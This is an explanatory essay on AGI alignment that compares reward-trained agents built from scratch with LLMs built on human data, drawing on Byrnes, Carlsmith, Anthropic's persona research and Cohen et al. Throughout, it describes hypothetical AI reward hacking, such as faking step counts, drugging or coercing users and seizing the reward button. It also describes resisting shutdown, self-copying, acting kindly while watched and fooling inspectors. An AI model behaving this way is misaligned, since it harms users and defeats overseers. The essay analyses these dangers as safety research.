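### What a capable planner could do with a fitness reward

Silver and Sutton suggest a fitness reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. Byrnes asks what a very capable planner might do to raise it.

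Suppose the reward for a day is one point for every 10,000 steps, one for every eight hours of sleep, and up to one for a healthy heart rate. A user who follows good advice might walk 12,000 steps and sleep for eight hours, which earns 2.2 points plus something for heart rate. But if the agent straps the user's step counter to a paint shaker, the counter might register 100,000 steps and earn 10 points. Drugging the user to sleep for 16 hours would double the points for sleep. The agent could also threaten to kill the user unless they exercise all day.

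The designers could respond by counting no more than 10,000 steps a day. The paint shaker would still be the better plan, because it would reach that limit every day, while a person might not. If they also required the counter to detect a pulse, forced exercise would become more attractive. Each patch blocks one strategy and leaves the agent to find the next best, which is why Byrnes thinks this approach is futile.

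Whatever its plan, the agent also has a reason to stop the user from turning it off or giving it a new goal, since either could reduce the points it earns. It has more to gain from longer projects. Given five years to raise a user's Spanish exam results, an agent could make copies of itself to earn or steal money around the world, then spend the money on tutors or on bribing the examiner.

*Foom & Doom 2* acknowledges that many LLM researchers find such stories almost comical, because an LLM asked for help with paperclips responds with common sense. Byrnes answers that an RL agent's motives come from its reward function, which is code, not a request in ordinary language. A developer could have a language model read the request and judge the results, but the agent could then look for results that fool the judge. DeepSeek's researchers avoided neural judges in training DeepSeek-R1-Zero for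 a similar reason.

RL systems already do things much like tampering with a step counter when they play games, but nobody has seen one coerce its user. The agent in the example would do so only if it could plan well in the real world and nothing it had learned discouraged coercion.

A shorter-term goal, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour, would remove most of the motive for elaborate schemes. DeepMind researchers have studied a technique called MONA that similarly limits an agent's planning. Byrnes thinks it is too limiting, because an AGI will probably need long-term goals. Silver and Sutton want AI to find effective strategies that people don't understand, while the MONA researchers treat such strategies as a danger. Byrnes thinks both are right, because the ability to find these strategies makes an agent more capable and less safe.

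### Why "train, observe, fix" could stop working

Developers already have a way to deal with reward hacking. If they don't like what a trained agent does, they turn it off, change the reward function or the environment, and train it again. With the boat, they could add rewards for passing waypoints along the course.

This works well, and Byrnes expects it to keep working for some time. It works on the boat because the boat's AI doesn't account for the possibility that someone might edit its reward. A much better planner could foresee the correction. It would prepare for its own shutdown as it would for any other obstacle to its plan, just as someone who suspects the cafeteria will be closed brings a packed lunch. It might behave perfectly while people were watching and meanwhile copy itself to computers outside their control.

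Developers might get some warning, for example by catching an agent trying to hide something. Byrnes fears that they would treat the incident as another bug, train the agent until the behaviour disappeared, and consider the problem solved. They would also have little commercial reason to stop, because the agents would keep getting more useful and profitable until the method failed.

Experience with RL systems supports the claim that the method works on weak agents, but Byrnes's claim that it will fail on strong ones is a prediction that depends on timing. One commenter suggested Silver might reply that developers will be able to work on the problem by trial and error before any AI can do irreparable damage. That is plausible if agents first resist correction clumsily, while developers can still study why. Byrnes's prediction requires that developers learn too little from those early failures.

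Another commenter expected reward hacking to hinder developers before it became dangerous. If a company set a million AIs to work on AI research and they hacked their rewards, they would write papers that look good but are wrong and code that passes its tests but doesn't work. Progress would stall until somebody found a real fix for reward hacking, which would also remove much of the danger.

Byrnes replies that a simple button would get around this. A person presses it to reward the agent, but only when sure they won't regret it later. If the task is to earn $1 billion, the person waits until the money is in the bank and checks where it came from. The person doesn't have to understand the business, just as people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The agent would be very useful, but its goal would be to get the button pressed, so the arrangement would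 work only until the agent was strong enough to take the button. Byrnes compares this to controlling people by getting them addicted to a drug that only you can make.

The commenter objected that waiting for human verdicts would lose most of the value of automation, and that people can't grade work that is beyond them. Byrnes accepts that the button would fail for alignment research, where people often believe wrong arguments. So reward hacking might well hold back work that is hard to check, but it would be much less of an obstacle to making money or writing software that customers can try, and those uses pay for further development. A third commenter worried about the worst case, in which developers keep reward hacking under control long enough to automate AI research but not long enough to automate alignment research.

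### What LLMs take from people and RL agents do not

Byrnes doesn't think this description fits the LLMs of 2025. He believes that they are mostly as nice as they seem, and he gives the credit to pretraining. During pretraining, a model adjusts its weights to reduce this loss:

loss = −log p(next token | preceding text)

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the token that a person wrote. The model then generates text by drawing tokens from the same probabilities, so if it has learned that people tend to write "you're welcome" after "thank you", it will write "you're welcome" too. *Foom & Doom 2* calls this a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior". The model copies the kindness in people's writing along with everything else in it.

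In the human brain, predicting speech is separate from producing it. When you predict what a friend is about to say, you are predicting sounds, and to say the same words yourself you would have to send commands to your larynx. People do imitate each other, but because they want to. You may be more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does.

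A self-taught agent would observe people without wanting to be like them. Byrnes gives the example of a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. An observer can learn that Ahmed wants ice cream, that he gets it after a few minutes, and that nobody minds him standing there. These facts give the observer a reason to join the queue only if the observer already likes ice cream. Understanding Ahmed's feelings doesn't change this, since hunters also think about what an animal wants before they kill it. Most people who saw Ahmed would also feel perhaps sympathy or a wish to fit in. Byrnes attributes that to innate social drives, which an AI won't have unless somebody builds them in.

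If he is right, a self-taught system won't adopt human values by reading the internet or living among people. It will learn what people value, perhaps in great detail, and can use that knowledge to help or manipulate them. It also won't become cooperative by habit, because an agent that benefits from cooperating in 95% of situations still has no reason to cooperate in the other 5%.

The two training methods do differ in this way, but it is less certain that imitation explains how LLMs behave after further training. Byrnes estimates that 99% of their competence comes from imitation, and illustrates this with partly invented numbers. A model's chance of producing a certain difficult proof might be 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RL on human or AI feedback, and 30% after RL on problems with checkable answers. Counted in powers of ten, pretraining contributes 47 of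 about 49.5, or 95%. But that share depends heavily on the choice of scale. For a mathematician who wants the proof, most of the improvement comes from the two rounds of RL, which raise the chance from 0.1% to 30%.

Byrnes expects this RL to make models less trustworthy. Pretraining leaves a model with a lot of behaviour that is reliably nice, a little that is nice only until there is an opportunity for betrayal, and some that is grumpy or incoherent. RL on people's preferences removes most of the grumpiness, but it can't separate the two kinds of niceness because they look the same to the people giving feedback. RL on checkable tasks then rewards whatever succeeds, including cheating. He bases this last step partly on theory and partly on reports from heavy users that the newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors.

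### Why Byrnes rejects the two-level reward

Silver and Sutton's answer to bad rewards is to let users' feedback correct them. Byrnes takes this to mean a small learning system inside the reward function. The user has one button for "good" and one for "bad", and the small system uses the presses to set the weights on perhaps 100 measurements, such as body mass index, company profits and Facebook likes:

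reward = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

A clever method of choosing the reward's weights would not help if a capable agent could raise the reward in some terrible way under any choice of weights. Byrnes calls the set of options "a 100-dimensional snake pit". Making the user's approval the overall goal would not help either, because the agent could then force the user to approve.

Silver and Sutton also rely on signs of human distress to trigger a change in the agent's goal, though Silver said on a DeepMind podcast that this needs an enormous amount of research. An agent without social drives would treat distress as just another measurement, which it could reduce as effectively by drugging people as by helping them.

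Byrnes admits that he may have misread the scheme, which the essay describes only briefly. A neural network could also learn a subtler reward than a weighted sum. He thinks this would change how the agent cheats but wouldn't prevent cheating.

A commenter objected that the agent will be too weak to coerce anyone while its values are forming. Any attempt would earn disapproval, so it might learn to avoid coercion. Byrnes replied that a chess program also learns early that losing its queen is bad, but a strong program still discovers when to sacrifice it.

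The comparison is imperfect because a chess program can freely try queen sacrifices in millions of games, whereas an agent that people always punish for coercion might never find out that coercion can earn reward. Its critic could then keep scoring coercion badly even where the reward function would not, much as people who avoid a drug never learn how rewarding it is. Byrnes accepts that goal misgeneralization could cancel out a bad reward function in this way, but says that Silver and Sutton give no reason to expect it.

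### Sutton's answer

Sutton and Byrnes argued about the criticism on X in April 2025. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton said that the AIs people find threatening "don't even exist yet". He asked whether the threat comes from the AIs themselves or whether people project it onto something unfamiliar. That September he told a conference in Shanghai that fear of AI is exaggerated and that certain organisations and people stoke it because they benefit, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

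Sutton also doesn't assume that people should always stay in control. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton argued at a 2023 event that giving advanced AI agents autonomy may one day be desirable, and even necessary. So his disagreement with Byrnes is partly about what would count as a good outcome.

Byrnes answers that Sutton is willing to predict what future AI will be able to do by reasoning about algorithms, and that the same reasoning applies to what it will want. He argues that Europeans could have gained by trading peacefully with Native Americans, but often gained more by killing or enslaving them and taking their possessions. By contrast, working people could rob their retired parents, but most don't want to. Byrnes concludes that when one group becomes much more powerful than another, the weaker group's safety depends on what the stronger one wants.

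Sutton points out that these systems don't exist, which is a good reason to be unsure of any prediction about them, including his own. His suspicion of the people who warn of the danger is irrelevant to whether a particular reward function would work. Byrnes has asked both men to write their reward functions in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, so that others can look for flaws.

### Would a superintelligent LLM be safer?

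If imitation makes LLMs nice, developers might stay with them. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence; Byrnes, 2026) argues that this won't work.

An AI that can run innovative companies for years or found new sciences must have some way of finding actions that achieve such things, since random actions almost never would. Byrnes sees only two ways that work in practice. The AI can imitate people, or it can use what he calls consequentialism, which means it has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them. An AI that searches this way uses whatever works, so "it's bad to lie" tends to become "it's bad to get caught lying".

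Byrnes doesn't think imitation can take an AI far beyond what people already know. In the discussion of the post, he imagines sealing millions of LLMs in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. For them to develop new sciences, as humanity did, something in the box has to choose which new ideas to keep based on whether they work. As the models learn more and more from this process, the influence of human text fades. Byrnes therefore expects that LLMs either will never become superintelligent or will become ruthless on the way. He thinks the first is more likely.

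If Byrnes is right, every route to superintelligence is dangerous by default, so his argument is only a limited case against the self-taught route in particular. The difference is that LLMs have some protection until RL wears it away, while a self-taught system never has any.

One reader asked how Byrnes knows there are only two explanations. He answered that if another approach could plausibly lead to superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This is weak support for such an important premise.

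Another reader thought that training in good character, which developers could continue as the AI learned, was more than 50% likely to keep the AI nice. People also interpret new experiences through their existing values, which often strengthens those values. Byrnes replied that an AI that keeps learning without human input needs some measure of success to keep it from going astray, and that with enough training this measure would override the niceness. But developers could keep adding character training so that its share of the training never shrank to nothing, and Byrnes hasn't shown that the measure of success must override the niceness in that case.

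A third suggestion was to select for honesty by having equally capable AIs check each other for deception. Humans evolved under similar pressure, since someone who only pretended to care about friends would probably end up with fewer of them. Byrnes thinks a ruthless agent could copy anything an honest one does to win trust. He doesn't think it would struggle to keep its story straight, because people easily switch between talking about a television character and the actor. Evolution could also change the brain's reward function, whereas developers usually write an AI's reward function themselves and don't subject it to selection. If they discarded a scheming agent and trained another with the same reward function, Byrnes would expect the same result.

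Byrnes says he would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained an AI by RL from random weights, and got one that wasn't a psychopath. Ineffable Intelligence plans to use a similar training method. He would probably also be confused if a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, became unrecognisable as any language and the model still wasn't a psychopath.

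These tests are hard to apply because Byrnes expects a capable and ruthless agent to act kindly while people are watching. Kind behaviour is therefore evidence against his view only if the agent is too weak to pretend or researchers can read its motives by examining its internals.

### The human brain as a possible solution

Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, because many people are both highly capable and kind. He infers that something in the brain's reward function makes kindness and fitting in feel good in themselves, and he is trying to work out what it is.

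*Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that social and moral drives are unlike most rewards in RL textbooks, which usually depend on what the agent does and what happens in the world. Social drives also depend on what the person is thinking, so Byrnes believes the brain has a rudimentary way of reading its own thoughts and basing rewards on them. This could explain why many people feel bad about deceiving a friend even if the friend will never find out. A reward that depends on somebody pressing a button can't penalise a deception that nobody discovers.

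Not everyone agrees that human motives come from built-in rewards. In academic slides, de Font Reaulx objects that this would make love and science mere means of getting more reward. The slides describe an alternative view, that reward comes from satisfying goals people have acquired. If that is right, a developer who copied the innate drives might still not get human values. A commenter on Byrnes's first post thought that people get most of their values from evolution and from imitating others, and that an agent's own RL could never supply them. Byrnes agrees that people learn a lot from their culture, but thinks they copy it because their innate drives make them want to.

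Even if Byrnes is right about the brain, its reward function might not work in a machine. He notes that an adult's kindness may come from growing up in a human body, in a human community and at human speed, and developers couldn't realistically raise an AI that way.

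## The case for building on human data

Developers can train an AI on an enormous record of what people have written and done. Supporters of this approach expect it to save a lot of time, because the system starts with much of the knowledge it will need. They also think it is safer, because the system learns human concepts, language and norms before developers start training it with rewards.

### Hassabis's hybrid route

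Demis Hassabis ran DeepMind when it built AlphaGo Zero and now runs Google DeepMind, but he would build AGI on human knowledge. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Demis Hassabis*), he said he sees no theoretical reason why a system couldn't learn everything from scratch, but he thinks "by far the quickest way" is to use the knowledge that people have already collected on the web and elsewhere. He would start with a large model trained on that knowledge and add planning and search like AlphaZero's. Some researchers at Google DeepMind still work on learning from scratch, which Hassabis values because an algorithm that succeeds without prior knowledge should also succeed with it.

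In this hybrid, the large model would be the world model, and the better it predicts, the less the system has to search. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions, and Hassabis says a human grandmaster considers perhaps a few hundred before each move.

But AlphaZero learned without human games, so its win shows that a good model is valuable wherever it comes from. Hassabis's case for human data depends on how long a system would take to learn an equally good model of the whole world by itself.

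*AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) gives an example from biology. An average protein could fold into roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes, far too many to check. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned which shapes are plausible from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over several decades, and could then predict a new protein's structure within seconds. Those structures are measurements of nature, so AlphaFold is a good argument for using what people have already discovered, but a weaker one for having an AI imitate how people write or think.

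In January 2026 Hassabis told Alex Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, that he was sure large foundation models (general-purpose models such as LLMs) would be a key component of AGI. He thought AGI would probably also need one or two more breakthroughs. One of his candidates was continual learning, which Sutton's company is also working on. Both men see an important gap in today's systems, but Hassabis would fill it by building on foundation models, while Sutton would start without them.

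### Why a head start matters so much

Trial and error can only reinforce a success that has already happened. Suppose a task involves 50 choices in a row, each with 10 options and one right answer, and the system earns a reward only if it gets all 50 right. If it chooses at random, it will succeed once in 10⁵⁰ tries. If training on human data lets it pick the right option 80% of the time, its chance is 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000. At a million tries a second, the first success would take less than a tenth of a second on average with that training and about 3 × 10³⁶ years without it.

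LLM developers face a milder form of this problem. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a Chinese LLM, describes a training rule in which the model makes 32 attempts at a problem and learns from how each attempt's reward compares with the group average. If all 32 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. With a success rate of one in 70,000, only about one group in 2,200 would contain a success. For mathematics and science, the developers therefore chose problems that their previous model solved rarely or never but that stronger models could solve.

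The 50-step task is close to the worst case for learning from scratch. If the environment rewarded every correct step, a system that remembered what had worked could finish in at most 500 tries. Self-play also helps, because one side wins every game of Go, even when both players move at random. This is one reason AlphaGo Zero's success doesn't carry over easily to tasks such as proving a hard theorem, where random attempts would all fail. To learn such tasks from scratch, a system would need a series of easier tasks leading up to them. Clune wants an algorithm to generate that series.

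A human prior can also make a task harder. Suppose one of the 50 steps is something a person would do only once in 10,000 times. A random system would be 1,000 times more likely to take it. The system with the human prior would still complete the whole task about once in 560 million tries, compared with once in 10⁵⁰ for the random system. On these numbers, random choice is better only when at least 12 of the 50 steps are this unlikely for a person. Silver and Sutton may be right that human data steers systems away from some discoveries, but starting from nothing would be faster only for discoveries that require many steps people would almost never take.

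### Human concepts before any reward

Byrnes's developer could not write code that refers to "curing Alzheimer's". Referring to that goal is easier with an LLM, because pretraining has already connected the words to extensive knowledge about the disease. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) thinks the same is true of moral concepts. A pretrained model has to understand what people mean by honesty or helpfulness early on, so later training can build motives around those concepts.

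Carlsmith contrasts this with evolution, which could not give our ancestors the goal of spreading their genes because they had no concept of genes. Evolution had to rely on drives such as hunger and affection, and people now often act on those drives in ways that don't spread their genes.

Like Byrnes, Carlsmith accepts that understanding a concept is different from caring about it. He argues only that a motive is more likely to form around a concept the model already has. He also notes that fairly basic training on human feedback has produced good behaviour, including in situations somewhat unlike those in training. In his view, people who worry about alignment often count every bad incident as evidence and overlook the cases in which a model behaved well.

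### Character as a selection from human characters

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) go further and argue that an LLM's whole personality comes from its pretraining data. To predict novels, speeches and forum arguments, they say, a model has to represent who is speaking and what that person wants, so it learns to simulate a wide range of characters, or personas. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users talk to.

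On this account, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. This would explain why a model that researchers trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests also began to express a desire to harm people. Someone who secretly sabotages other people's programs may well be malicious. When the researchers changed the prompts to ask explicitly for insecure code, the same training no longer had this effect, which would fit this account because writing bad code on request is not a sign of malice.

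Researchers also found a pattern of internal activity in OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controls this kind of misbehaviour. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The training apparently strengthened a type of character that the model had already learned.

Human data also gives models examples of bad AI behaviour to imitate. In one test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Claude's later training seems unlikely to have rewarded this answer, but making paperclips is a standard goal for dangerous AI in stories and thought experiments. Marks and colleagues want developers to add stories about AI systems that behave admirably to the training data. They cite an experiment in which more descriptions of good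 AI behaviour in the pretraining data made the assistant behave better, and more descriptions of bad behaviour made it behave worse.

Human data gives developers a familiar set of characters to choose from, though it doesn't guarantee good values. A self-taught system would have no such set. Marks and colleagues observe that the networks that learned chess and Go from random weights became good at pursuing a goal without any human character to draw on. Asking "what sort of person would do this?" would be a poor way to predict a self-taught system's behavior.

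It is less clear how much of an LLM's behaviour the Assistant accounts for. On one extreme view, the underlying model has alien goals of its own, which the Assistant hides. On the other, the model has no goals and merely runs the character, much as an operating system runs a program. Marks and colleagues report a result that fits poorly with the second view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between a harmless probability problem and a program for poisoning a city's water. The model completed the message with the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Before its later training, the model had usually given the two results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected what the model wrote as the user.

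More reinforcement learning could also create goals that belong to no human character. Anthropic's shorter summary, *The persona selection model*, lists this as one of the company's two main doubts about this account. Marks and colleagues have not noticed the account becoming less accurate as developers expanded this training in 2025, but they call this an intuition and give no measurement.

### Making it costly to leave the human prior

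Developers can use the reward itself to keep a model close to its human prior. They subtract a penalty for moving away, so that training maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the human prior, E[r] is the average reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

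KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / π₀(a))

The sum covers every possible action *a*. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and large if π often takes an action that π₀ hardly ever takes. For example, if π always takes an action that π₀ takes with a probability of one in a million, the divergence is log(1,000,000), or about 13.8.

To find the best policy, set the derivative of the objective with respect to each π(a) to zero. The probabilities must still add up to 1, which introduces a constant λ that is the same for every action:

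r(a) − β · [log(π(a) / π₀(a)) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(r(a) / β)

The best policy therefore starts from the human prior, π₀, and multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with the action's reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a belief, with π₀ as the initial belief and the reward as new evidence.

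Suppose a model can choose between two actions. The ordinary one earns a reward of 1. The harmful one earns 2, because the designers made a mistake in the reward function, but people almost never do it, so its prior probability is one in a million. The formula gives these probabilities that the trained model will take the harmful action:

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Harmful action starts at one in a million | Both actions start at 50% |
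|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 3 in a million | 73% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 99.995% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | Over 99.9999% |

At β = 0.1, for instance, the reward makes the harmful action about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times more likely relative to the ordinary one, which raises its probability from one in a million to about 2%. The human prior almost cancels the designers' mistake when the penalty is strong but has little effect when it is weak.

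A self-taught system is more like the right-hand column. It would rarely stumble on an elaborate harmful plan while acting at random, but such a plan would be no less likely than an equally elaborate harmless one. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, notes that when two outputs have the same prior probability, the reward alone determines which is favored.

A serious drawback of the penalty is that it would deter the model just as strongly if the one-in-a-million action were a winning move that no expert would play. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes tests of a similar method, which penalises departures from a policy known to be safe. When the best policy was very different from the safe one, there was often no penalty strength that stopped reward hacking without also stopping the improvements the designers wanted.

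A very large error in the reward can overwhelm even a strong penalty, a problem that *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) analyses. If the error in the example gave the harmful action 20 points instead of 2, the model would take that action 99.4% of the time at β = 1.

Some developers no longer use the penalty. *GLM-5*'s developers removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI doesn't use it for its Kimi models, according to Nathan Lambert in *Lecture 10* of a course on training LLMs after pretraining. Others still find it useful. In *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains models to operate software through its graphical interface, removing the penalty made the model settle too early on a narrow range of actions.

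A model trained without the penalty still keeps much of the human prior at first, because in RL it learns from its own attempts, which initially come from that prior. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that among the many ways to solve a new task, RL tends to arrive at one close to the original model. It also found that RL preserves the model's earlier skills better than training on examples does. But if only very unhuman behaviour earns a high reward, even the closest solution may be far from anything people do. A model could also keep its earlier skills while losing its earlier values.

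The KL penalty may not protect what matters most, either. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a forum discussion, began with the observation that the bizarre solutions common in game-playing systems of the 2010s seem rarer in LLMs. One participant doubted that the penalty deserved much credit, because it makes a model write natural sentences but the model could still write "long beautiful paragraphs" that end in blatant reward hacking.

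### Why an imitator can be a weak safeguard

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) raises a deeper objection. Developers would like to keep an AI close to what trustworthy people would do, but they only have a model that imitates those people. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out actions that the people would never take, so it gives each one a small probability, which RL can then exploit.

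Suppose no trusted employee would ever delete the company's backups, but the imitator puts the chance at one in a million because its training data can't rule that out. An AI that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the real employees, because it has a small chance of doing something they never do. A small penalty for diverging from the imitator therefore doesn't prove that the AI behaves much as people would.

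The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every pattern of behaviour a computer program could describe and treats shorter programs as more likely. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Take any hypothesis about how the trusted people behave.
2. Add a clause to it, so that after some event that has never happened before, the people start doing whatever maximises the AI's reward.
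3. Both versions fit everything the imitator has seen, so no amount of past data favours one over the other.
4. The imitator can therefore hold only the length of the extra clause against the new version. If the clause takes 20 bits of code, the new version keeps at least 1/2²⁰ of the original's weight, or about one in a million.
5. An RL agent can wait for the event and then start maximising its reward. The divergence from the imitator is about 14, however long the agent continues.

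A real clause would probably need more than 20 bits, but that number would still not grow with time. More training data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available LLM. An RL agent played a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral wrote the student's replies and served as the agent's human prior. Another model rated how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. They found a fixed penalty hard to tune, so they capped the agent's total divergence from the prior in each conversation at either 10 or 20.

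With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the rating model scored as neutral, at 0.5. The empty turns left room for many such scores. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences, but after that Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none. With a budget of 10, the teacher tried the same thing with moderate success.

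With a budget of 10, an agent can make a behaviour certain even if its prior probability was one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent had moved further from real people than its budget suggests. When they made the conversations longer without raising the budget, the silences became no less common, so a low average penalty per word is little reassurance in a long conversation. An AI judge preferred the original Mixtral's teaching in 85% of comparisons with the agent that had a budget of 10, and in 89% with the agent that had a budget of 20.

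A silent teacher is far from a catastrophe, and Cohen and colleagues say today's systems are too weak to fail in the way their theorem describes. The experiment supports the narrower claim that RL can find a simple behaviour people would hardly ever show and use an imitator's uncertainty to keep doing it.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 5%, 1% and 0%, the cautious imitator uses 0%, and no reward can then make the agent choose it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. In theory, the requests become rarer over time. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and Cohen and colleagues expect it to allow only "decently-superhuman performance".

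That limit came up in the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. One participant thought this kind of safety plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that if people can tell what deserves a reward in a new situation, they can probably also tell what normal behaviour would be. The answer was that people would be delighted if an AI cured malaria, even by steps no person would have thought of. This is close to Silver and Sutton's case for grounded rewards.

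The objection is about adding RL to an imitator. Two of the researchers who raised it, Cohen and Hutter, argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that even a very advanced system trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. The objection also does not favour learning from scratch. A human prior may protect people less than it appears to, but a self-taught system would have no such protection unless its developers trained an imitator separately and penalised the system for departing from it.

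### How human-like a safe system has to be

Carlsmith's essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that training gives an AI a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligence acting on them would create a world with almost nothing people value. Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that even LLMs have rather alien motives. But he thinks the argument applies mainly to an AI that people trust to shape the whole future without correction, and he doesn't want to build one.

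Carlsmith would rather build an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power or resist shutdown. Its motives don't have to match human ones everywhere, as long as they lead to safe behaviour in the situations it meets. Programs that identify cats make mistakes on specially altered pictures that would fool no human, so they evidently don't recognise cats exactly as people do, but they can still be reliable enough to use. He also imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", which matches honesty in training but differs in some other cases. This AI is dangerous only if it meets one of those cases and then does something disastrous.

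The kind of motive matters too. Carlsmith wants an AI to ask whether an action follows its instructions now, rather than how to maximize future obedience. An AI with the second aim might resist being shut down so that it could keep obeying. But he accepts that people will also want AI to pursue long-term goals, such as making money over ten years. An AI with a goal like that will tend to look for ways around its rules. Even if its sense of right and wrong were entirely human, an AI that won't lie may find a way to gain power without lying, much as Byrnes's fitness agent finds a new trick whenever the designers block an old one.

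If Carlsmith is right, a self-taught AI wouldn't necessarily be catastrophic just because its motives were alien, but his kind of safety would be harder to achieve. It requires the AI to interpret instructions as people mean them, and a self-taught system would first have to learn human language and concepts. It also requires developers to predict how the AI will behave in situations they haven't tested, which Carlsmith agrees is harder when its motives are alien. He would also prefer AI not to have long-term goals beyond those in its instructions, whereas Silver and Sutton want systems that pursue a reward over months or years.

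Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he still calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien drives to turn down chances to take power. If people ever have to do this, he wants them to move to a safer arrangement as quickly as possible.

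## The case that avoiding human data could be safer

A model trained on human text learns about kindness and honesty, but also about how people deceive each other, what they fall for and how they gain power. Some researchers therefore think an AI might be safer if it knew less about people. Ravi Mhatre, whose firm Lightspeed Ventures backs Ineffable Intelligence, holds a similar view. He believes Silver's approach may be a better way to build aligned AI because it relies less on learning from human behaviour, according to *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*.

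### An AI that knows little about people

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant set out the argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human model" to mean anything a system has learned about what people want, approve of or tend to do. Their main concern is that this knowledge makes a system's work harder to check.

Suppose a city wants an AI to design its public transport. The developers first test the AI on invented cities, and it produces designs that look sensible, with convincing evidence that they would work. If the AI knows a lot about transport but nothing about people, the designs are probably as good as they look. But if it has also learned what people approve of, it may have found a bad design that looks good to them.

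An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose 10% of a system's designs are good and inspectors approve 90% of the good ones. If the system knows nothing about the inspectors, perhaps they approve only 5% of its bad designs. An approved design then has a 67% chance of being good (0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045)). If a second system knows what inspectors like and gets 60% of its bad designs approved, with the other figures unchanged, the chance falls to 14%. Knowing about people would presumably also help the second system design better transport, but 57% of its designs would have to be good for its approved designs to be as trustworthy as the first system's.

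Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies old exam papers instead of the subject, which makes a high mark weaker evidence of what the student knows. The problem can also arise without a human model, because developers who keep rejecting and repairing systems until one passes inspection may end up with one that happens to fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker, because it acts only when the developers change the system.

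The same knowledge would help an AI manipulate people or hide its activities from them. It could also make a programming mistake much worse. If a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of the objective, a puzzle-solving AI would try to solve as few puzzles as possible, while an AI built to satisfy human preferences would try to frustrate them.

It might also be easier to verify that an AI knows nothing about people than to verify that it has good intentions. If developers could read enough of a network's internal activity, they could look for any reasoning about people at all. If the AI has to think about people for its work, developers have the harder task of telling whether it is thinking about how to help people or how to manipulate them.

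However, an AI without a human model is hard to direct to human ends. Somebody has to specify each task exactly, without referring to what people want, and such specifications usually leave out things people care about, as the reward for Byrnes's fitness coach did. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this problem. They also point out that a superhuman theorem prover would not obviously lead to a good future, and that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever chose them.

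AlphaGo Zero shows that a system can be superhuman at something while knowing nothing about people. That might also be possible in parts of mathematics, physics and engineering. But much of the work an AGI would have to do involves people, so the argument supports building powerful specialised systems more than building a self-taught AGI.

An agent trained without human data may not stay ignorant of people, either. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from users and the internet, so their agents would learn about people as they worked. Even an agent that only did physics would have a reason to study people if it had a long-term goal, because people could help or obstruct it. It could then understand people without caring about them, like Byrnes's observer in the ice cream queue.

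Kumar and Garrabrant didn't consider their arguments decisive. They wanted more research on safe AI without human models, which they thought the field had neglected. Among other things, they suggested training an AI in a computer-generated world, where it would be much less likely to learn about people than if it trained on human text and video.

### Raising an AI in a simulation

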